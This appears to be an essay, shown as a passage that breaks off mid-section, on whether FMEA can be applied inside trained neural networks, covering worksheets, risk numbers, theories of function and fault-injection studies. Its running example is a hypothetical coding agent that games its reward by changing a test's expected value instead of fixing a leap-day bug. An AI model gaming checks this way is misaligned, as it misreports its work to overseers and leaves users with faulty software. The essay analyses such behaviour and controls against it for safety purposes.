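# FMEA inside trained neural networks and the missing unit of analysis

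## What FMEA requires of the parts it analyses

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for working out, one part at a time, how a system can fail and what happens when it does. An analyst lists the parts, writes down what each one is for, lists the ways it could fall short of that purpose, and traces the consequences of each failure. The result is a table, often a very large one, with a row for each failure of each part. Engineers apply FMEA to aircraft, cars, power supplies and medical procedures, preferably while the design is still easy to change.

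FMEA came out of American military procurement. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*, the military first set the procedure down in 1949 as MIL-P-1629 and revised it in 1980 as MIL-STD-1629A. SAE, the society of automotive engineers, published its first document on the subject in 1967, which is evidence against the claim in Mohr's (2002) training slides, *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, that SAE reliability engineers originated the method. NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and Ford adopted it in the 1970s after the trouble with its Pinto. The Department of Defense cancelled the 1980 standard in 1998 without replacing it, though military and space engineers still use it.

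The current general standard for FMEA is IEC 60812, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018). It gives the purpose of FMEA as "to establish how items or processes might fail to perform their function". The 1980 military standard did not cover software, but IEC 60812 applies to hardware, software and processes including human action, according to the scope statement in the Slovenian edition from SIST (2018). *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), from the German car industry's association, VDA, lists AI models among the software to analyse, along with drivers, firmware and cloud applications.

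The AI models in question are mostly trained neural networks, whose inner parts nobody designed for a purpose. Whether an analyst can apply FMEA to such a network depends on what they have to know about a part before filling in its row of the worksheet.

### The worksheet

The most explicit public account of the columns is still the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). From left to right, the analyst enters:

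- an identification number and the name of the item, which is the part that the row is about (a plainer word for it is the unit);
- the function of the item, in a concise statement that also covers its relation to neighbouring items;
- a failure mode, meaning a way in which the item can fail to perform that function, together with its probable causes;
- the phase of the mission in which the failure happens;
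- the effects at three levels: on the item itself, on the next larger assembly, and on the whole system;
- the means by which an operator would notice, and whatever backup, alarm or operator action would soften the blow (many newer worksheets call these entries controls);
- a severity class, from I for a failure that may cause death or the loss of the weapon system down to IV for one that merely means an unscheduled repair.

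In the step-by-step method of IEC 60812, which BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018) reproduces for British users, the analyst divides the item into elements, identifies functions and performance standards for each element, and only then looks for failure modes. Controls, effects and causes come afterwards.

The analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, so a thousand parts give a few thousand table rows rather than the millions that pairs of failures would give. The Department of Defense makes an exception for failures that nobody can detect. For these, the analyst must also work out which second failures would be catastrophic or critical when combined with the undetected one.

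Analysts choose among several kinds of FMEA according to what they have to work with. A hardware FMEA starts from physical parts, which the analyst picks out from drawings, and usually works upwards to the system. A functional FMEA starts from the outputs that the system must deliver and works downwards; it suits cases where nobody can yet identify the hardware items one by one, or where the system is too complex to build up from its parts. That may look like a way around a system with no clear parts. But the functional approach rests on the premise that "every item is designed to perform a number of functions", so it relieves the analyst of drawing boundaries only where a designer has already handed out the jobs. In a process FMEA, finally, the rows are about the steps by which people make a product or deliver a service. BSI's examples include spraying paint and ordering a drug from a pharmacy,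 and a typical failure mode is fitting the wrong drill bit. (Training a model is also a process with steps.)

### Ways in which a function can fail

Mohr's slides work through the example of an old electric pressure cooker with a heating coil, a thermostat, a spring-loaded safety valve, a lid clamp and a pressure gauge with a red zone. The operator watches the gauge and times the cooking at the right pressure. The gauge's function is therefore to show the operator the pressure inside the vessel, and one can write that down without ever having seen the gauge work.

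To find the failure modes, the analyst checks the function against a standard list. The Department of Defense gives seven conditions to check as a minimum: premature operation, failure to operate at the prescribed time, intermittent operation, failure to stop at the prescribed time, loss of output, degraded output, and any other condition peculiar to the system. Car makers mostly use the list in the FMEA handbook that VDA and its American counterpart AIAG, the Automotive Industry Action Group, published in 2019. That list also has seven entries, illustrated here with the gauge.

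| Failure type | Meaning | On the pressure gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | The function stops altogether | The needle drops to zero and stays there |
| Degradation | Performance declines over time | The reading drifts a little further from the truth each year |
| Intermittent function | The function comes and goes | The needle sticks, then jumps free |
| Partial function | Performance falls short | The needle never gets past half the true pressure |
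| Unintended function | The item acts at the wrong time or in the wrong direction | The needle rises while the vessel is cold |
| Exceeding function | The item goes above the acceptable limit | The gauge reads well above the true pressure |
| Delayed function | The item acts too late | The needle enters the red zone a minute after the pressure does |

A needle at zero is a loss of function when the vessel is hot but correct behaviour when the vessel is empty, so none of these entries describes a needle position alone. The analyst can tell the two cases apart only because the gauge's function was specified first.

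### One row with numbers

Mohr gives the gauge two failure modes, a false high reading and a false low one, with the same causes for both: a defect, or a knock. He puts the harm to people in the worst severity class in each case. The usual way to rank such rows is the risk priority number (RPN), which is the product of three ratings, each normally from 1 to 10:

$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

S stands for severity, O for occurrence (how often the failure mode arises) and D for detection. The detection scale runs opposite to what newcomers expect, with 10 for a failure nobody would notice in time. The ratings below are illustrative, but the failure modes and effects come from Mohr.

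| Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Controls | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False high reading | Operator thinks the food has reached pressure | Undercooked dinner, with bacteria and toxins alive in it | None | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| False low reading | Operator keeps heating | Overcooked dinner; explosion or burns if the other protections fail too | Thermostat, safety valve | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |

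The false high reading is the less dramatic failure, but it has the highest RPN because it is harder to detect. When the gauge reads too low, the safety valve releases steam, which the operator can notice. When it reads too high, the food is undercooked but can look perfectly done. If the designer adds a second gauge and the operator is warned when the two disagree, D for the false high reading might fall from 8 to 3 and its RPN to 90.

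The risk priority number (RPN), the product of the severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D) ratings, is crude. The ratings are ranks, so a detection rating of 8 does not mean twice the difficulty of a 4, and multiplying them has no strict meaning. A potentially lethal failure with S = 10, O = 2 and D = 2 scores 40, while a nuisance with S = 2, O = 5 and D = 5 scores 50. AIAG and VDA dropped the RPN from their 2019 handbook for similar reasons and replaced it with an "action priority" that gives severity more weight. BSI keeps the RPN in an annex, along with a modified version and a matrix of severity against likelihood.

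### The criticality number

The military standard has a more ambitious ranking, and it shows better than the RPN how much an analyst must know about a part. When an FMEA includes such a ranking of failures by severity and probability, engineers call it FMECA, the C standing for criticality. For each failure mode the analyst calculates

$$C_m = \beta \, \alpha \, \lambda_p \, t$$

The four factors come from different sources. The failure effect probability β is the chance that the loss in question follows once the failure mode has occurred. The analyst judges this value, and the Department of Defense gives only bands for it: 1.00 for an actual loss, between 0.10 and 1.00 for a probable one, up to 0.10 for a possible one, and 0 for no effect. The mode ratio α is the fraction of the part's failures that take this particular form. It comes from test or operating data or, if there are none, from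 the analyst's judgement. The ratios for a complete list of the part's modes must add up to one. The part failure rate λ<sub>p</sub> comes from a reliability prediction or a handbook, which gives a base rate for the type of part and multipliers for the conditions of use. The operating time t, in hours or cycles, comes from the definition of the mission.

The standard's worked example starts from a part with a base rate of 0.10 failures per million hours. Multipliers of 1.5 for the application, 40 for the environment and 1.2 for quality raise this to 7.2 failures per million hours, so most of the rate is owed to where the part has to work. The mission phase lasts one hour and β is 0.5. Two failure modes fall into severity category II, with ratios of 0.3 and 0.2. After scaling by a million to avoid strings of zeros:

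$$C_{m1} = 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 7.2 = 1.08 \qquad C_{m2} = 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 7.2 = 0.72$$

The item's criticality number for category II is the sum, 1.80, or 1.8 such losses per million missions of that length. A third failure mode, in category IV, accounts for the remaining half of the part's failures. With the same β, its criticality number would also be 1.80, but the analyst never adds it to the category II total, because a sum of lost aircraft and unscheduled repairs would be meaningless.

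The Department of Defense warns that these numbers, despite their decimals, rest partly on subjective judgement and serve only to rank failures against each other. Where no failure rates exist, it allows five verbal levels instead, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". Software analysts nearly always lack failure rates. In its pages on event tree analysis, a related method, VDA notes that software has no reliable failure probabilities like those for hardware, which rules out a quantitative estimate in most cases.

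### Five requirements

The Department of Defense never lists the conditions a part must meet to have a row in an FMEA worksheet, since the question hardly arises with pumps and relays. The conditions can be derived by asking what the analyst must already have to fill in each column. The five conditions are a boundary, a stated function, a finite list of failure modes, traceable effects, and stability.

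To fill in the item column, the analyst has to be able to identify each item and say where it ends. For hardware, this information comes from design data and drawings, which show each item and the system function it performs. Mohr adds that an FMEA cannot start until the designers have selected the system's elements at the level to be analysed. Even in a car, some parts are hard to place. One engine-driven belt may power both the water pump and the power steering, and Mohr advises either counting it with one of them or giving it its own row as an interface. The analyst cannot leave it out or count it under both, which would count its failures twice.

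FMEA depends most on the function column. The analyst has to take each part's function from the requirements on the system, before and independently of observing what the part does. A blown fuse, as Mohr points out, has not failed, because blowing is its job, but a break in the wire next to it is a failure. Electrically the two events are the same open circuit, and only the stated functions distinguish them. If the analyst had defined each part's function by recording what it did, neither part could ever have been found to fail.

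FMEA needs a finite list of failure modes for each part. For familiar parts the list is short. A relay's contacts can stay closed or stay open, and its coil can burn out or short. The list must also be complete, because otherwise the mode ratios α cannot add up to one. In practice, "complete" means complete as far as anyone knows. VDA states that FMEA does not guarantee completeness, that the analysis excludes states nobody has specified or modelled, and that this limitation matters more in software because of its complicated state transitions and emergent behaviour.

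To fill in the three effects columns, the analyst must be able to trace a failure from the part to the system. The Department of Defense requires block diagrams for this purpose: a functional diagram of what feeds what, and a reliability diagram of which functions depend on each other and which can replace each other. With these, the analyst can trace a stuck valve to a pressure drop and then to a lost brake. The single-failure rule also depends on the diagrams. It holds everything else fixed while one part fails, so the other parts must stay as they were, or at least change in ways the analyst can predict from the diagrams.

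An FMEA table has no column for stability, but it stays useful only if the parts it describes are stable. If designers change the system, the analyst must repeat the FMEA for the redesigned portions, which implies that the old rows still hold for the rest. The failure rate λ<sub>p</sub> carries the same assumption, since the part on the test bench and the part in the aircraft must be the same kind of thing. A gauge remains a gauge throughout the day, and one built next year from the same drawing has the same needle. In a neural network, a unit would have to keep its identity and function across different inputs, and still exist after the developer retrains the network.

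### What a trained network is made of

VDA asks for three things before a risk analysis of software begins: a description of what the software does, its requirements, such as speed and tolerances, and an allocation of its functions to elements of its architecture. For ordinary software, a programmer can supply the allocation from memory, for example that one module parses dates and another sends invoices. Nobody can do this for a trained network because of how such networks are made.

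A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers, carried out in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step, and passes the output to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay fixed. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the last layer gives a probability for each token that might come next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A model becomes an agent when that program also carries out commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a test, and feeds the results back in as further text.

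Engineers choose the number of layers, their size and how they connect, but training sets the weights. The weights start out random, and a language model is first trained to predict the next token in a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a later stage, training by reward, the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In both stages the algorithm adjusts all the weights at once towards one overall score, and nobody assigns a job to any particular weight or group of weights.

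### A row with two empty cells

Suppose a company trains a coding agent on tasks that each consist of a program with a bug and a set of tests. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. One program calculates the number of days between two dates for a billing system, but doesn't account for leap days. A test checks that 1 January 2024 to 1 January 2025 comes to 366 days, the program returns 365, and the test fails. The agent changes 366 to 365 in the test file and runs the tests again. They all pass, so the reward is 1. Researchers use the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose, and call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward.

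An analyst who has to prevent this would like a row like any other.

| Item | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Local effect | System effect | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | Changes the expected value in the test and leaves the bug in place | Reward depends only on whether the tests pass | All tests pass on a faulty program | Invoices that span a leap day come out one day short | Read-only test files; further tests that the agent cannot see; a reviewer who reads the changes |

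The right-hand cells are easy to fill in, and some are useful immediately, since locking the test files requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But the first two cells are empty, and that affects the entries next to them. In the gauge's row, the failure mode was a way for the gauge to fall short of its function. Here, the failure mode describes what the whole agent did, which a hardware worksheet would list much further right, among the effects. The cause is a fact about the training set-up and does not identify any part that somebody could strengthen, back up or replace.

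The numbers also can't be worked out as they would be for a gauge. The analyst can rate severity, and can measure occurrence by running the agent on a thousand tasks and counting. If the agent edits the tests in thirty of them, the rate is 3 per cent, but that rate is for the whole agent on those thousand tasks. The criticality formula requires a part's failure rate and the share of that part's failures that take this form. While the item cell is blank, there is no part to attach either number to.

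An FMEA can list "the coding agent" as its item, but then it has only one unit to analyse. If someone found a group of weights without which the agent never touches a test file, those weights could be the item, but it would be unclear what to enter as their function. If their function is to get the tests to pass, they performed it, and the row records a success. If it is to repair faulty code, they failed, but the company wanted that from the agent as a whole, and nobody assigned it to those weights.

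## Whether a learned part has a function it can fail to perform

Car makers encountered the empty function cell before coding agents existed, when they began putting neural networks into self-driving cars. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, requires analyses such as FMEA to work out how faults lead to harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines where machine learning breaks the standard's assumptions, and many of its findings apply to any trained network.

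### No unit level

ISO 26262 treats software as a hierarchy of components, so an assessor can understand a complicated system one component at a time and check each against its own specification. This suits a conventional self-driving car, in which one component detects lanes, another plans a path and so on. In an end-to-end design, engineers instead train a single network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands, and nobody writes or specifies a lane detector.

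Salay and colleagues argue that the unit level, meaning distinct components that engineers can develop independently of the surrounding architecture, "no longer exists" in such a network. Someone might find parts with recognisable jobs inside the trained network, but they answer that this structure emerged during training and "can change arbitrarily" if engineers retrain the network on a slightly different training set. The layers aren't units either, because engineers choose them but training supplies the functionality. They are more like a general-purpose machine on which the learned program runs.

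Salay and colleagues attribute the instability to how training works. The algorithm improves the weights in small local steps and can end up at many different sets of weights, even when the training set stays the same. Two of the resulting networks may differ greatly in structure although they behave much alike, so an engineer can't simply reuse one network's assessment for its successor. Salay and colleagues ran no experiment on this. How well learned features and circuits survive retraining is an empirical question, which the sections on those units address.

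Livers also emerged without a plan, and doctors treat them as units without difficulty, so the fact that the structure emerged is not much of an objection by itself. Instability is a real problem, but FMEA already requires analysts to repeat the analysis for whatever the designers have changed. The weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed until the developer replaces them, so an analyst could do an FMEA of one version and discard it when that version is replaced. That would take a lot of work, but it would be possible. Even for a single version, the harder problem is deciding what to write in the function cell.

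Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning, and that engineers confine networks to single components inside a programmed architecture. This works only while the components stay small, because a component that grows to be the entire architecture is end-to-end learning again.

### One failure mode for everything

Salay and colleagues conclude that machine learning adds no new failure modes and that the existing advice on failure analysis applies. They accept that it brings new kinds of fault, namely a badly chosen network, a flawed learning algorithm or a poor training set. But they argue that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, and so cause one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures already take that form.

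This gives FMEA the finite list it needs, but the list's single entry is too broad to be much use. The pressure cooker's gauge would also have a single failure mode if the analyst wrote "incorrect reading", but that entry would not distinguish a false high reading from a false low one. Salay later worked on an FMEA with finer kinds of misclassification, but that analysis belongs with the whole model as the unit. Calling an output "incorrect" also requires a standard of correctness to compare it with.

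Salay and colleagues discuss a case similar to the coding agent that edits its tests. A car penalized for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. The researchers count this as a new type of hazard that still fits ISO 26262, because an engineer can trace it to a fault in the reward function. The corresponding fault for the hypothetical coding agent is a reward that depends only on whether the tests pass. A process FMEA could list this fault, but the reward function normally isn't in the finished product, so the row for the weights stays empty.

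### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

The standard of correctness for a learned part is in doubt. According to Salay and colleagues, *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, points out that ISO 26262 assumes engineers have fully specified a component's behaviour and can verify each refinement against its specification. A training set used in place of a specification breaks this assumption because it is always incomplete. Training doesn't count as verification either, because the algorithm fits the model to that same set.

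Spanfelner and colleagues also question whether anyone could specify a task like recognising a pedestrian. People seem to learn such categories partly from examples, and rules alone don't capture them. Salay and colleagues take this as a reason to use machine learning for such tasks and to settle for partial specifications, such as that every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. An engineer can use a rule like that to filter out false detections.

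Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, agrees that a complete specification is infeasible for all but trivial applications, and shows how far a partial one can go. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" has to become a statement of which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and how far hidden the system must still detect one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. He writes the result as a contract between assumptions A and guarantees G:

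$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

For every input that meets the assumptions A, the output of the machine-learning system M<sub>S</sub> must meet the guarantees G. Engineers can't check this for all inputs, so they measure the share of tested inputs that meet A but produce outputs that violate G. They accept the system if one minus that share exceeds a threshold.

For the coding agent, A might be that the task contains a faulty program and a correct set of tests. G might be that the agent leaves the tests unchanged and the program ends up correct. If the agent edits the tests in 30 of 1,000 tasks and makes no other mistakes, its measured failure rate is 0.03. Its success rate of 0.97 is below a threshold of, say, 0.999.

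The word "correct" in A matters because a test can be wrong. Suppose the test had expected 365 days between 1 January 2024 and 1 January 2025, and the program had rightly returned 366. A good programmer would then change the test, and an agent that did the same would have done its job. Like the nine-foot rule, "never touch the tests" is useful and easy to check, but only partial. Whether an edit is a failure depends on what the company needs the program to do, and a reward based only on passing tests doesn't measure that.

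### Function without a designer

Burton's contract covers the outputs of the whole system, so the analyst needs some other source of function for a part inside the network. Philosophers of biology have long needed one too, because hearts and kidneys have functions, and can fail to perform them, although nobody designed these organs.

One family of answers defines a part's function by why the part is there. Philosophers often call this kind of function a selected effect. On Larry Wright's formula, the function of X is Z if, roughly, X is there because it does Z. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, insists that "because" must refer to causal history. On her definition, also roughly, a part has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did F. Hearts have the function of pumping because ancestral hearts pumped and so helped to spread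 the genes for hearts. She denies that her definition overlaps with Wright's, since his "because" is about what Xs do now. Hers is easier to apply to a deployed model, because developers can keep records of past rewards and the rewards usually stop when training does.

Defining function by history has the advantage of allowing for defects. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, because that function depends on what ancestral hearts did and not on what this heart can do. Millikan accepts that, on this account, if scattered molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function. Similarly, two networks with identical weights could have parts with different functions if their training histories differed. An analyst who adopts this account therefore can't determine functions from the weights alone and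 has to consult the training records.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that scientists talk of functions when they explain how a system does something complicated by breaking that capacity down into simpler ones. An assembly line can make its product because each station can do its own task, and that task is the station's function. Cummins rejects the idea that a part's function explains why the part is there. On his definition, the function of x in a system s is to φ, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to ψ, if x can φ in s and the analysis adequately explains s's capacity to ψ partly by appealing to x's capacity to φ. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how blood carries food and oxygen round the body. Making a noise is not its function relative to that analysis, because the noise doesn't help explain circulation.

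On this causal-role account, a part must be able to perform its function. Millikan's main objection is that this can't make sense of a broken can opener, which is still for opening cans. Cummins had already allowed in a footnote that, if we have the designer's intentions in mind, we may say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't prevent any. FMEA depends on this usage, but Cummins sets it aside because the things scientists analyse often have no designer, or have one whose intentions may differ from the real function, as with complex computers.

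Researchers who study the insides of networks mostly use "function" in something like Cummins's sense. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a component's functional role by what activates it or what happens afterwards, preferably both.

The workflow in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) has an AI agent observe a component, propose a role for it, test the proposal by intervening, and only then choose a label from a fixed list. One of its guidelines is "Do not assume the role of any component in advance." That is good advice for finding out how a network works, but an FMEA has to start with what a part is supposed to do. Even a perfectly accurate description of what the part does would not give the analyst a standard it could fail to meet.

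### The part that edits tests

Suppose that such a team has found a group of weights that the coding agent needs in order to change a test file, and that the agent sometimes edited the tests during training and was rewarded for it. The group then has its current weights partly because earlier edits made tests pass. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly applies the selected-effect idea to language models, with the function of a configuration of weights depending on its role in minimising the training error. On this account, the group's function is to make the tests pass, so it works properly when it changes 366 to 365 and the tests pass.

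The analyst can now fill in the function cell, but the row that results is a strange one.

| Item | Function | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights that edit tests | Make the tests pass | Writes 356 instead of 365 | The test still fails | The company finds out that the program has a bug |

The company would welcome the failure in this row. The invoices that come out a day short do not belong in the table, because they result from the part performing its function.

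Training may not be enough like natural selection for this to work. Buller distinguishes a strong version of the historical theory, which requires selection for the trait, from versions that require only that the trait reproduce earlier items with the same effect. Training by reward resembles selection of behaviour, since the agent's attempts vary and training reinforces those that score better. But it doesn't select among the weights themselves, because the algorithm adjusts all of them at once. So the group might be left over from pretraining, when it helped to predict the next token in program code. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also uses training history to define success in a language model. That history often has more than one stage, with next-token prediction followed by reward from a second network that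 stands in for human reviewers. The same weights could get a different function from each stage.

Whether the part has failed also depends on what happened in training. If the test files had been read-only during training, the agent would never have earned a reward by editing them. The training record would then fit two functions equally well, "change the program until the tests pass" and "change whatever file makes the tests pass". Editing a test after deployment would be a failure under the first function and a success under the second. The argument that the part works as trained is therefore strongest where the developer can show that training rewarded such edits.

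On Cummins's account, the group's function relative to the agent's capacity to get tests to pass is to change the expected values. It plays no role in explaining the agent's capacity to repair code, so relative to that capacity it has no function to fail at. If damage left it unable to edit anything, it would lose its function, whereas a broken gauge keeps its function and fails to perform it. Neander (2017) argues that Cummins's notion isn't enough even for physiology, because explanations of how bodies and brains operate also use a notion of normal, proper function. If the same goes for networks, the obvious source of the norm is the training history, which again makes the function "make the tests pass".

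Either way, an FMEA that takes its functions from one of these accounts can leave the row for test editing empty while the agent goes on editing tests. The car makers' list of failure types does include "unintended function", which seems to fit this case. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) has a similar category. It distinguishes dysfunction, where an artefact does not do what it is supposed to do, from misfunction, where it may do so but also has unintended and undesirable effects. "Misfunction" describes the test editing rather well, but neither it nor "unintended function" can be applied without somebody's intention to compare the behaviour with.

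### What the developer intended

The developer's intention might supply the norm, just as the pressure gauge got its function from its designer. The company built the agent to repair faulty code, and changing a correct test is not repairing code, so on this view the agent failed.

Millikan's theory allows this reply. Besides functions that come from copying, she recognises derived functions, which a product gets from whatever produced it. A product can have a derived function even if it cannot perform it, and she holds that artefacts have functions. On this reading, the agent has the function of repairing code because the company made it for that purpose. The reward may also give it the function of making tests pass. An analyst should use the function the company intended, because an FMEA starts from the requirements on the system.

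The reply works for the agent as a whole, and a row with "the coding agent" in the item cell is valid. It doesn't work for the group of weights, because the company didn't know the group existed until the interpretability team found it. A programmer who writes one routine to save files and another to compare results has an intention for each. In training, the company's wishes affect the weights only through the score, and the edited test received a score of 1.

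Some philosophers hold that ordinary software never malfunctions, because every failure that doesn't come from the hardware is a design error. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply that this view assumes, among other things, that the software's makers have "complete control". Whether or not they have it over hand-written programs, nobody has it over a network's individual weights. So it would be odd to call the test-editing part a badly designed component, when the design error is in the reward.

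Safety engineers use a procedure called allocation to pass an intention down from a system to its parts. Under ISO 21448, a companion standard for harm that arises without a malfunction, they set acceptance criteria for each safety goal, then refine and allocate them to subsystems such as perception or decision functions. As Burton applies the idea, the failure modes are insufficiencies in the trained model that certain inputs reveal and that may come from the training data or the architecture. The requirements extend down to the trained model but not to the parts inside it.

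If an analyst wrote "leaves correct tests unchanged" in the function cell for the test-editing weights, they would only be repeating the whole agent's requirement, which would fit any other group of weights just as well. It is also an odd requirement for this group, whose only known effect is to change tests. If the group does nothing else, the company would rather not have it at all. The nearest thing in hardware is a spanner left inside an engine by a mechanic. The spanner can wreck the engine, but the engine's FMEA has no row for it, because it isn't on the drawings and has no function there that it could fail to perform.

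## Layers, neurons and weights as the units

Unlike the spanner, a network's layers, neurons and weights are part of its specified design. The file that defines the architecture gives the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect, so an analyst can tell exactly where layer 12 of the coding agent ends and can list every weight by its coordinates. A neuron here means one position in a layer's output together with the weights that feed it.

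These parts also fail in ways that hardware engineers recognise. Radiation, heat or a weak memory cell can turn a stored 0 into a 1, and a processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an analysis in which Meta found silent errors of this kind on about 1 in 1,000 of its machines. This figure is a first step toward estimating occurrence for the FMEA, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of hours the machines ran.

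### Fault injection

To find the effects of such a fault, engineers cause it on purpose and measure what changes. The procedure, called fault injection, goes like this:

1. Run the undamaged network on a set of test inputs and save its outputs. Engineers call this the golden run.
2. Choose a part: a weight, a neuron, a layer's output or a single processor instruction. With a language model, also choose the moment. The tool in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) can strike while the model reads the prompt, when it produces its first token, or at any later token.
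3. Flip one bit of a number in that part, or set the number to zero.
4. Rerun the same inputs and record the loss, for example as a drop in accuracy.
5. Repair the damage and repeat with another part, or with another random bit in the same part.

Each run ends in one of three ways. The fault may not affect the output, in which case engineers call it masked. It may change the output without warning, or crash the program.

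In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped bits in the weights of 19 image-recognition networks. In the eight smallest, which read handwritten digits, they tested every bit of every weight. The same test would have taken about 942 days on a large network with 138 million weights, so they flipped only the most dangerous bit in random samples of 20,000 weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In nearly every network, between 40 and 51 per cent of the weights were vulnerable. The introduction reports that all 19 networks had at least one weight that could reduce their accuracy by over 90 per cent, but the abstract reports this for only "most" of them.

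The damage depends mainly on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits, 23 for its digits, eight for its exponent and one for its sign. Take the number 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2<sup>−3</sup>. Flipping a low digit bit can turn it into 0.15625828, which hardly matters. Flipping the top exponent bit turns it into 1.25 × 2<sup>125</sup>, a 38-digit number far larger than anything the layer adds to it. So although 42 per cent of the weights in that 138-million-weight network were vulnerable, Hong and colleagues put the chance that a random flip does serious damage at only about 1.3 per cent, because it has to hit the right one of 32 bits. Someone who can choose the bit is much more likely to succeed, so an analyst should rate deliberate tampering separately from random faults. A simple control, capping the size of the activations, cut the vulnerable share in one network from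 47 to 3 per cent.

Engineers can also test a network layer by layer. Beyer, Morozov and colleagues (2020), in *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow*, flipped one random bit in a layer's output, repeated this 100 times for each layer, and compared the network's answers with those from the fault-free golden run. In their small traffic-sign network, the last layer was the most critical. In two larger networks, the most critical were the first pooling layers, which shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each patch. The ranking therefore doesn't carry over between architectures, and an analyst has to redo the test for each one.

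A single fault usually leaves a language model's output unchanged, but several faults together often change it or cause a crash. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults into the processor instructions of six small models, with 4,000 runs per model. On average, one fault led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7 per cent of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6 per cent. Injecting faults into instructions also exposed crashes from corrupted memory addresses, which an experiment on stored weights alone would miss.

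They then measured the failure effect probability β from the criticality formula, which an FMEA analyst normally has to guess. For each type of component, they took the runs in which its output differed from the golden run and calculated the share in which the model's final output was also wrong. This share was below 0.02 for the normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, and between about 0.03 and 0.06 for most of the other inner layers. It was highest for the output layer, which gives every token its score, and exceeded 0.18 there in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Meta uses a similar measure in designing its own AI chip. *PVF* (2024) defines this measure as the probability that corrupting a particular parameter leads to an incorrect output.

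### A single weight

Averages like these can hide a few parts that matter enormously. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set to zero one of the roughly seven billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B. The model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. At a perplexity of 6, a model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.) When Yu and colleagues restored that weight and zeroed 7,000 other outlier weights instead, some of them larger, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

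The weight is in the second half of layer 2's feed-forward block, which expands the list of activations and then compresses it. It multiplies an input that is already large and produces an enormous activation. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, that activation persists to the end of the network, where it keeps the probability of common words such as "the" low. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model continues with "cold" at 81 per cent probability. Without the weight, its top choice is "the", at 9 per cent. This traces the effect from part to system fairly well but incompletely, because when Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight and restored the activation by hand, they recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy.

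The result held up in a replication, but it doesn't give analysts a quick way to find such weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the coordinates published by Yu and colleagues in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the same kind of matrix and saw no effect. Those other models may still have super weights, since Yu and colleagues locate theirs by looking for spikes in the activations, and the largest weight often isn't a super weight.

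### Neurons that fail only together

FMEA treats each failure as the only one in the system. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found neurons for which this assumption gives the wrong answer. They examined 21 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to an input and ranked the neurons by how much their activations moved. Then they set the top neurons to zero, adding one at a time, until perplexity rose at least tenfold, which took between 3 and 45 neurons. After this, three models of about 70 billion weights scored zero on all seven test suites, from mathematics to following instructions.

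For two small models they also tested every combination of the critical neurons. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has four.

| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

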